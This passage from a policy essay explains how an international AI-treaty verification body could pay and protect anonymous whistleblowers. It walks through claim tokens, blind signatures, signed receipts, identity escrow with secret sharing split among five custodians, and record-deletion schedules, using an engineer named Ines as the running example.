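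The Crime Stoppers program in Greensboro, North Carolina, also tests what the claimant knows. City of Greensboro's *Crime Stoppers* explains that she must give two numbers, the information she originally reported, and the action that led to the arrest or recovery. Someone who had only found the numbers would probably fail. The program makes out the check to her code number, and she endorses it with the same number.

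Some programs also pay fairly early. Comox Valley Crime Stoppers' *The Crime Stoppers Promise of Anonymity* promises payment on arrest or charge, without waiting for a conviction. A verification body could similarly pay once inspectors had confirmed a violation, even if the government still disputed it. A source is less likely to lose a code if they have to keep it for four months instead of four years.

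These schemes leave some traces. A bank may have cameras, and anyone who reads a message with a branch and a date in it knows where and when to wait for the tipster. The body would have to delete such messages after the payment.

The size of the reward is a bigger problem. The SEC's awards in fiscal 2025 averaged about $1.25 million, roughly a thousand times Crimestoppers' maximum. Handing over that much at a bank counter would attract attention.

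### A claim token for a verification body

The body could keep the idea of a code but have somebody else make the payment. The code would then work as a claim token, which entitles its holder to a reward without naming her. It could work like this for Ines:

1. When she submits her report, her own computer creates a long random claim code. The body receives only a hash of it, so a thief who copies the body's files can't claim her money.
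2. Inspectors confirm the violation. A panel sets the reward from the report alone and leaves a message in her mailbox.
3. Ines enters the claim code, and the body gives her a signed payment token and cancels the code.
4. She takes the token to an intermediary, such as a bank or foundation in a third country. It checks the signature, makes whatever identity checks the law requires, and asks the body whether anyone has already used the token.
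5. The intermediary pays her from money the body deposited in advance.

The whistleblower's report would go to the body and her name to the intermediary, so neither would have both. This separation matters because the draft treaty's duty to share information with the United States and China would also cover the body's payment ledger.

If the token had an ordinary serial number, someone who obtained both sets of records could match Ines to her report. A blind signature would prevent this. Her computer picks a serial number and scrambles it, and the body signs the scrambled version without being able to read the number. Her computer then removes the scrambling, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. When the intermediary later sends that number to the body, the body can tell that the signature is its own but not which report it was issued for.

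Blind signatures help only if several people hold tokens of the same value. With ten $1 million tokens outstanding, a thief with both sets of records would have ten possible reports for each name. If the body had approved only one reward that year, the thief could match the name to the report with certainty.

The intermediary's list would still be dangerous by itself. If a lab that had just been caught found one of its engineers on a list of people who had collected rewards, it could infer who had reported it without seeing the report. The intermediary should therefore be an institution that pays many people for other reasons, and it should not record why it paid Ines.

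### Ineligible claimants, shared tips and stolen tokens

A reward program has to exclude some people. The SEC asks sources on its form whether they work for a law enforcement agency or a foreign government, or are close relatives of an SEC employee. A verification body would need a similar rule for relatives of its own staff, because an inspector who noticed a violation could get his brother to report it and share the money. It should not copy the question about government employees, because it particularly needs sources in state projects.

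The intermediary could make these checks by looking for each claimant on a list of the body's staff and asking her to sign a declaration about her relatives. Beijing's draft rules require an anonymous claimant to promise that she does not belong to an excluded group. They also require working contact details, so they offer less anonymity than a code number does.

Complicity is harder to judge, because sources often learn of a violation by taking part in it. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the source had participated in the misconduct or profited from it. A verification body could do something similar without learning who its sources were. After each inspection, it could give the intermediary the names of the people who ordered the violation, and the intermediary could refuse or reduce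 any claim by one of them.

A violator and an employee could also arrange a violation to collect the reward. Beri and Baker propose keeping the reward smaller than the sanction, but a body that can't impose fines has to compare the reward with whatever else the violator would lose. The draft treaty lets people keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (a widely used AI chip) without monitoring. If chips cost $30,000 each, someone could buy 17 for $510,000, fail to declare them, and have a friend report the violation. A $1 million reward would leave the pair with a $490,000 profit even if they lost every chip. Rewards for small violations should therefore be small.

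Two honest people may also report the same violation. The SEC divides an award mainly by how significant each person's information was and when it arrived. The body could do the same without names, but it would need to know which report came first. If it recorded only the month or quarter of arrival to protect sources, it could also number the reports in order.

The body should not split the reward equally among the reports. Ines would receive three quarters of the money if she sent three reports under three codes and a colleague sent one. Paying for what each report added would remove this advantage, because her second and third reports would add nothing.

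Anyone who obtains a token may be able to cash it. A source could sell hers to someone ineligible, or her manager could find it and learn that she had reported. A lab could offer its staff twice the reward for any token they handed in. Greensboro's questions about the original tip would stop a thief who had only the token, but a source who was selling it or under threat could supply the answers.

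The body could give each source a second code to use under duress. It would look valid, but entering it would return a message that the claim had failed. The message would be believable, since most claims at the SEC fail. The body could also issue a claim code to everyone who opened the reporting page, whether or not they sent anything. A manager who found the code in Ines's desk would then have evidence that she had opened the page, but no proof that she had reported.

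### Taxes, banks and sanctions

Large payments attract questions from governments and banks. In the United States, a whistleblower award is taxable income. Ines would have to report such an award to her tax office or break the law. The agreement could exempt rewards from tax, but she might still have to explain the money to her bank. The intermediary could give her a letter describing the payment as lawful without giving the reason for it.

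Rules against money laundering are harder to avoid. Banks generally have to identify their customers and keep the records for at least five years. If the body paid ten rewards a year through an intermediary that had to keep records for five years, a breach lasting four months would expose about 53 people. The body could not shorten that period by itself, though the governments that signed the agreement could write an exception into their laws.

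Sanctions could block a reward. The draft treaty allows the Executive Council to call for sanctions after it finds a violation, and these might forbid payments to the country or company where the source works. Ines's report would then have caused the sanctions that stopped her reward. The founders could prevent this by exempting rewards from sanctions in the agreement. The intermediary would still check her name against sanctions lists, but it could do so without telling the body who she was.

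### What each way of paying leaves behind

The body has four main ways to get money to a source. The table shows who could later connect her with it.

| Method | Record it leaves | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Copy of her identity document, client file, two bank transfers | The lawyer and the banks; the body knows the lawyer's name |
| Trust | Trust deed, list of beneficiaries, bank transfers | The trustee and the bank, and in some countries a government register |
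| Cash | Withdrawal record, possibly camera footage, but no name | The body's bank and the place where she collects it |
| Cryptocurrency | Permanent record of the transfer, and an identity check when she converts it | Anyone can read the transfer on a public ledger; the exchange holds her identity |

A lawyer is the most practical choice where sources can find one they trust. South Korea's anti-corruption commission has provided free lawyers for anonymous reports since 2019, so sources there don't need to be able to afford one, and only the lawyer's name appears on the report. The SEC expects most lawyers in its program to work for a share of the award, so sources with weaker cases might not find one. In a country where the state controls the legal profession, hiring a local lawyer could put a source in more danger than having none.

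The main advantage of a trust, which holds money for someone else's benefit, is that Ines could leave the reward there until she changed jobs or moved abroad. Both lawyers and trustees would have to keep her name secret for years, which is a larger problem than paying her.

Cash reveals the least about the recipient, but it suits only small sums. A million dollars in $100 bills weighs about ten kilograms. American banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and splitting a withdrawal to avoid the report is a crime. Cash could work for expenses or a small first payment, the way Crimestoppers uses it.

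If the body paid Ines in Bitcoin, anyone who knew its account number could follow the coins from one account to the next. The trail usually leads to an exchange, where she would have to show identification to turn the coins into ordinary money. Some cryptocurrencies hide the sender, recipient and amount, but many exchanges refuse them, and a bank would still ask how she got a million dollars.

None of these methods hides the money once Ines spends it. If she paid off her mortgage a few months after inspectors visited her data center, her colleagues might guess why. The intermediary could pay her in installments, but $1 million over ten years is still more than $8,000 a month. It would also have to keep her details for those ten years, and with ten new rewards a year it would eventually hold about 100 names at a time. The intermediary could instead hold the whole sum until she asked for it,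 which would attract less attention, but it would have to keep her name on file until then.

A source in a closely watched state project may never be able to spend a reward safely at home. The body could keep her claim open, with no name attached, and pay her if she later received asylum in another country. That country would already know her name, and the government she had reported would find it harder to inspect her bank account.

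## Who should hold a name when one is needed

Some sources would be safer if somebody outside their country knew who they were. Suppose police arrest Ines, the data-center engineer, two months after inspectors visit her building, and charge her with stealing trade secrets. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, mistreating a whistleblower is itself a violation, and the Executive Council can respond by calling for sanctions. But Ines reported anonymously and can't reach her mailbox from a cell, so the verification body might read about her arrest without realizing that she is its source.

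This is probably the best reason for keeping a name. But the threat of sanctions would be weak if the United States or China had made the arrest, because the Council at first consists of those two countries.

A name may be needed for other reasons too. To claim legal protection, a source may have to prove that she reported. An accused government may want to question its accuser, and auditors may want to check that the body's sources exist. In most of these cases, a signed receipt that the source keeps would work about as well as a name in the body's files.

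### How a signed receipt would work

The body could issue a receipt without learning who Ines is:

1. Her computer combines her name with a long random number and calculates a hash of the two.
2. She sends the hash with her report.
3. The body's server adds the date and a hash of the report, signs the result and returns it to her.
4. If she ever needs to prove that she reported, she shows a tribunal the receipt, her name and the random number. The tribunal recalculates the hash and checks the body's signature.

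If the hash didn't include the random number, her managers could hash every employee's name until one matched. Including her name keeps anyone who buys or steals the receipt from using it, because their own name would produce a different hash.

A receipt would give Ines limited help if her employer fired her. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and gave a different reason, which she denies. Sayidali and her coauthors argue that almost no one could prove it was retaliation. The hard part of such a case is usually showing what the employer knew and why it acted, and neither a receipt nor a name in the body's files can show that.

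The date on the receipt could be useful evidence, for example if Ines's performance reviews were excellent until the month after she reported. The server could put the exact date on her receipt and then delete it, so that the body's own records would still show only the quarter. Some sources will have other evidence. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, half first reported to somebody inside their organization, so their employers would have trouble denying that they knew about the complaint.

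Asylum requires a little more, because the draft treaty offers it to people who gave "credible information" in good faith, and to their families. After the inspection, the body could leave a second signed note in Ines's mailbox confirming that her report was credible. She could include her children's names in the original hash, and the country granting asylum would check their passports itself. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1951 Refugee Convention requires a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" and may need amending to cover AI whistleblowers. Until then, an official receipt might help persuade an asylum officer that the fear is well-founded.

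An accused government might claim that the body had invented its source. The inspectors' findings would be the best answer, and Ines's name would add little to them. Her identity matters more if the case depends on her word, for instance if she reported that a manager had told staff to falsify a safety test. The government could then fairly complain that it had no chance to question her. The analysts could ask her through the mailbox whether she would testify, and her receipt would show that she wrote the report. If she refused, the body should drop any allegation that rested only on her word. It would lose some true cases this way, but having her name on file would not make her willing to testify.

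Auditors would mainly want to know whether the body had ignored reports or invented them. They could read a sample of the reports and send each source a question through the mailbox. If sources returned as often as they do at NAVEX's typical customer, about 6 out of 20 would log in. That would be enough to catch an officer who had invented most of his sources, though he could invent one without being caught. If he had invented a source to collect a reward, the auditors could ask the intermediary that paid it who received the money.

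Keeping a receipt is dangerous, because a manager who found it on Ines's computer would know she had reported something. She could leave the receipt and the random number in the mailbox, but she would lose both if she forgot her codename. She could also give them to a friend abroad, who could speak for her if she were arrested. The body therefore needs to arrange for someone to hold a source's name mainly when the source is in real danger and has no such friend.

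### Choosing a holder

Someone other than the investigators on a case should hold the source's name and release it only under set conditions, an arrangement called identity escrow. The holder could be a separate office within the body, the source's lawyer, an independent trust, or several custodians who have to act together.

The body could keep its registry of names on a computer that never connects to a network, in a locked room with its own staff. A remote hacker couldn't reach it, but an employee, or a spy who got a job there, could still copy it. The director could also order the staff to open it, and the draft treaty's duty to share information would let the United States or China ask for it.

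A lawyer outside the body could hold the name, as lawyers already do for the SEC's anonymous sources. Ines could choose one in a country she trusts. A thief who broke into that lawyer's office would find only the names of the lawyer's own clients, although a few specialists might end up representing most of the sources. Small law firms are also unlikely to withstand an intelligence service. Many countries protect communications between lawyers and clients, but the exceptions vary, and a government that licenses lawyers can threaten to revoke their licenses.

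An independent trust could afford better security than a small firm, and holding names could be its only job. But it would collect every name in one place, under the courts of one country. The founders would also have to state in the agreement that the trust's records are not the body's information. Otherwise the United States or China could argue that the trust was a way to avoid the duty to share.

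| Holder | Who could steal the name | Who could demand it legally | Who could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's offline registry | Its staff, or a spy among them | The United States and China, under the draft treaty | The director and the member states |
| The source's lawyer | Anyone who can break into a law office | Courts where the lawyer works, within the limits of legal privilege | The authority that licenses the lawyer |
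| An independent trust | Its staff, or hackers if it has a network | Courts in its host country | The host government and the trust's funders |
| Five custodians, any three of whom can open the name | Someone who gets into three of them | Courts with power over three of them | Someone with influence over three of them |

### What archive immunity covers

International organizations' archives are usually immune, which means states may not search or seize them. A case involving the European Central Bank shows how this can work in practice.

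On July 6, 2016, Slovenian authorities searched the country's central bank and seized paper and electronic documents. These included all communications sent through the governor's email account, according to AEA-EAL's *ECJ judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia, December 17, 2020* (2020). Some of the documents belonged to the archives of the European Central Bank (ECB). The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020) that Slovenia had broken EU law by seizing those documents unilaterally and then failing to cooperate properly with the ECB to remedy the breach.

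The ruling came more than four years after the search. The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia breached EU law on inviolability of ECB archives* reports that an adviser to the court had found that Slovenia neither showed which documents it needed for its criminal case nor returned the rest. A late ruling in its favor might satisfy an organization but not a source, because the police could have read her name on the day of the search.

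The court interpreted the immunity broadly. As Zieliński (2025) explains, the immunity covers EU archives kept by national central banks, and even documents the banks wrote themselves if those documents relate to the shared tasks. A verification body could ask for similar wording to protect records that custodians hold on its behalf. The EU's definition comes from its own protocol, so courts elsewhere wouldn't have to follow it.

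The immunity also belongs to the organization, which can waive it. According to AEA-EAL, the ECB said it would not refuse to waive protection for the seized documents under certain conditions. If a verification body had the same power, a director could let the police read Ines's file without asking her. The founders could prevent this by requiring the source's written consent for any waiver that would reveal her identity.

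Archive immunity would not protect the file from hackers or stop the body from giving it to member states under its own rules. It probably would not cover a copy that Ines's lawyer kept for her.

### Splitting a name among five custodians

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, divides a secret so that no single custodian can read it. In a three-of-five scheme, five custodians each hold one share. Any three can recover the secret together, and any two learn nothing.

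The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. A computer can turn a name into a number, but a small number makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the secret is 7. The computer picks a random curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 2x + x², and gives each custodian the value at one point:

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

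Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22, which is 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. Custodians 1 and 2 can't do it alone. If the missing share were 23, the secret would be 8, and if it were 24, the secret would be 9, so they can't tell from their two shares which secret is more likely. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which removes the hints that ordinary whole numbers could give.

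If each custodian has a 10 percent chance of being compromised in a year, and these chances are independent, the chance that three or more fall is about 0.9 percent:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81 percent
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045 percent
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001 percent

The risk with a single registry of the same security would be 10 percent. Splitting the name therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about twelve, but only if the custodians are independent.

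Shared software would make it much more likely that several custodians are compromised at once. Suppose half of each custodian's risk comes from one program that all five use, so that a single flaw exposes every share. Each custodian still has a 10 percent chance of compromise, but the chance that three or more are compromised rises to about 5 percent. The custodians should therefore use different software from different suppliers, although this will cost more.

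The custodians should also be spread across countries, with no more than two in any one. If three are in one country and its government has a 10 percent chance of seizing their shares, the name is no safer than in a single registry. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China should host no more than two between them, because they might cooperate against a source who had embarrassed both.

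If the shares never change, splitting a name among five places eventually becomes riskier than keeping it in a single registry, because a thief can steal one share this year and another in five years. After 15 years, the chance that at least three shares have leaked, enough to reveal the name, is about 94 percent, compared with a 79 percent chance of a leak from a single registry.

| Arrangement | Kept for 1 year | Kept for 15 years |
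|---|---|---|
| Single registry | 10% | 79% |
| Five custodians, shares never replaced | 0.9% | 94% |
| Five custodians, shares replaced every year | 0.9% | 12% |

Custodians can replace their shares without reassembling the name. Each custodian adds to their share a value from a new random curve that equals zero at zero, which changes every share but not the name. Old shares then can't be combined with new ones to recover the name. This works only if the custodians destroy their old shares, including any in backups.

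A scheme that is hard for thieves to open can also lock out people with a good reason to open it. If a fire, a bankruptcy and a forgotten password destroy three of the five shares, nobody can recover the name. If each share has a 10 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least three is again about 0.9 percent. Requiring only two shares to recover the name would cut the chance of a lockout to about 0.05 percent but raise the chance of theft to about 8 percent. Requiring four would swap those two figures. A government could also cause a lockout by persuading three custodians not to cooperate.

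A lockout is only a nuisance while Ines is free, because she can give her name again. It would be serious if she were in prison, which is the situation the custodians are there for.

### Whether encryption can replace deletion

Even if the body encrypts its names well, it still has reason to delete them, because a thief could keep the encrypted files until he found a way to read them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. If researchers discovered a flaw in the body's encryption, the body could re-encrypt its own files with something stronger, but not the thief's copy.

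This danger became less hypothetical on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Files stolen years ago could therefore be vulnerable too, if the affected algorithms protected them.

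The companies named no algorithms in the announcement and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell which stored files are at risk. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The discoveries don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed two days earlier that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms "currently in use". Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to say which algorithms, or whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to Martin's (2026) article in The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said the threat would remain "the domain of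 national security". That should reassure bank customers much more than a verification body, whose most dangerous opponents would be national security agencies.

A new body could use the post-quantum standards from its first day, while the US government has given its own agencies until 2030 to finish switching. But these standards may not be safe indefinitely. Anthropic found a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method poses no practical threat now, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

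Both are public-key standards, for exchanging keys and signing messages. A stored file normally depends on a different kind of cipher, most often AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened version of AES, though the attack does not affect any system in use. So there is no public evidence that a properly encrypted file can be read today without its key. But a source may need protection for decades, and nobody can promise that a cipher will last that long. Britain's NCSC warns in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is developing "more quickly than we are used to".

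Encryption therefore can't replace deletion. It delays when a thief can read the names, while the retention period determines how many names he has. If he copied the encrypted file in 2030 and broke the cipher in 2040, he would have every name that the body had not deleted by 2030. The body still needs encryption, because deleting a name doesn't remove it from a copy that a thief already has.

For the same reason, destroying the key to an old backup keeps the backup unreadable only as long as no one can break the cipher. The body should use this method for backups it can't easily erase, and erase the rest.

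Secret sharing avoids the problem if the custodians divide the name itself. Many systems encrypt a file and divide only the key, so a thief who copied the file could wait until the cipher could be broken and read the file without the custodians' shares. A name is short enough to divide directly, and two shares of it reveal nothing, however powerful the thief's computer is. But if the body sent the shares over the internet, somebody could record the encrypted messages, decrypt three of them later and recover the name, so couriers should carry the shares on paper.

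A broken signature algorithm would cause a different problem by letting anyone forge the receipts that sources use to claim asylum. This is easier to fix in advance, because the body could keep a list of the hashes on its receipts and sign the whole list again with a newer algorithm, without anyone needing to know who the sources were.

### A release rule and deletion schedule for Ines

Suppose Ines reports in March, and inspectors confirm the forbidden training run in April. In May her managers begin questioning the nine engineers who could open the schedule she copied. She has no friend abroad she trusts with her receipt, so on her next visit to the body's secured office she decides to leave her name with the custodians.

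A computer with no network connection splits the name into five shares and prints them. Ines seals each share in an envelope, and a different courier takes each envelope to a custodian. No more than two of the custodians are in any one country. Ines also writes instructions that, if the police detain her, the custodians may give her name only to an asylum official in a country she has chosen.

The release rule could work like this:

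- Ines can have her name released or destroyed at any time by sending a request from her mailbox.
- The case team can't see the name. If police arrest somebody who might be the source, the team can ask the custodians whether that person's name matches.
- Three custodians in at least two countries must each check that the arrest happened and agree that the request is justified. The ECB applies a similar test before it passes on a source's details, asking whether an authority's reasons are "relevant and proportionate".
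- The custodians combine their shares on an offline computer that shows only "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, it also prints the name for the official whom the source has chosen.
- The case team can ask about only one person in each case unless all five custodians agree to another question. Otherwise a corrupt analyst could go through the names of all nine engineers.
- The custodians never release a name to help analysts judge a report, or because an employer or a member government wants it.

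In July a newspaper reports that police have arrested Ines. The case team asks the question, the answer is yes, and the asylum official receives her name. The official's government could raise the arrest under the draft treaty, which gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. But if the police only suspect Ines, raising the arrest would confirm that she was the source. She should say in her instructions whether she wants a formal complaint or a quiet offer of asylum.

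A court might order a custodian to hand over its share. The custodian could challenge the order, and one share alone would reveal nothing. The custodian should not destroy its share after receiving the order, because that would be a crime in many countries. The custodians therefore need to set the deletion dates before anybody asks for the name.

| Record | Who holds it | When they delete it |
|---|---|---|
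| Ines's original memo and spreadsheet | Case team | In April, when inspectors confirm the violation |
| Edited report without identifying details | Case team | When any dispute over the finding ends |
| Reassembled name | Custodians' offline computer | As soon as it has given its answer |
| Five shares | Custodians | 30 days after Ines reaches safety, or 12 months after she deposits them if no arrest occurs |
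| Log of requests, by case number only | Custodians | After five years |

Ines could renew the 12-month period from her mailbox if she still felt in danger. If she forgot, the custodians would delete her name, and she would have to deposit it again. If she were in prison when the period ended, they would keep the shares until she was free, because they would already have confirmed that she was the source.

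The asylum country would keep its own record of Ines, which the custodians could not delete. They also could not prove to her that they had destroyed their shares. But she would not have to trust all five, because once any three have destroyed every copy of their shares, nobody can recover her name from the remaining two.
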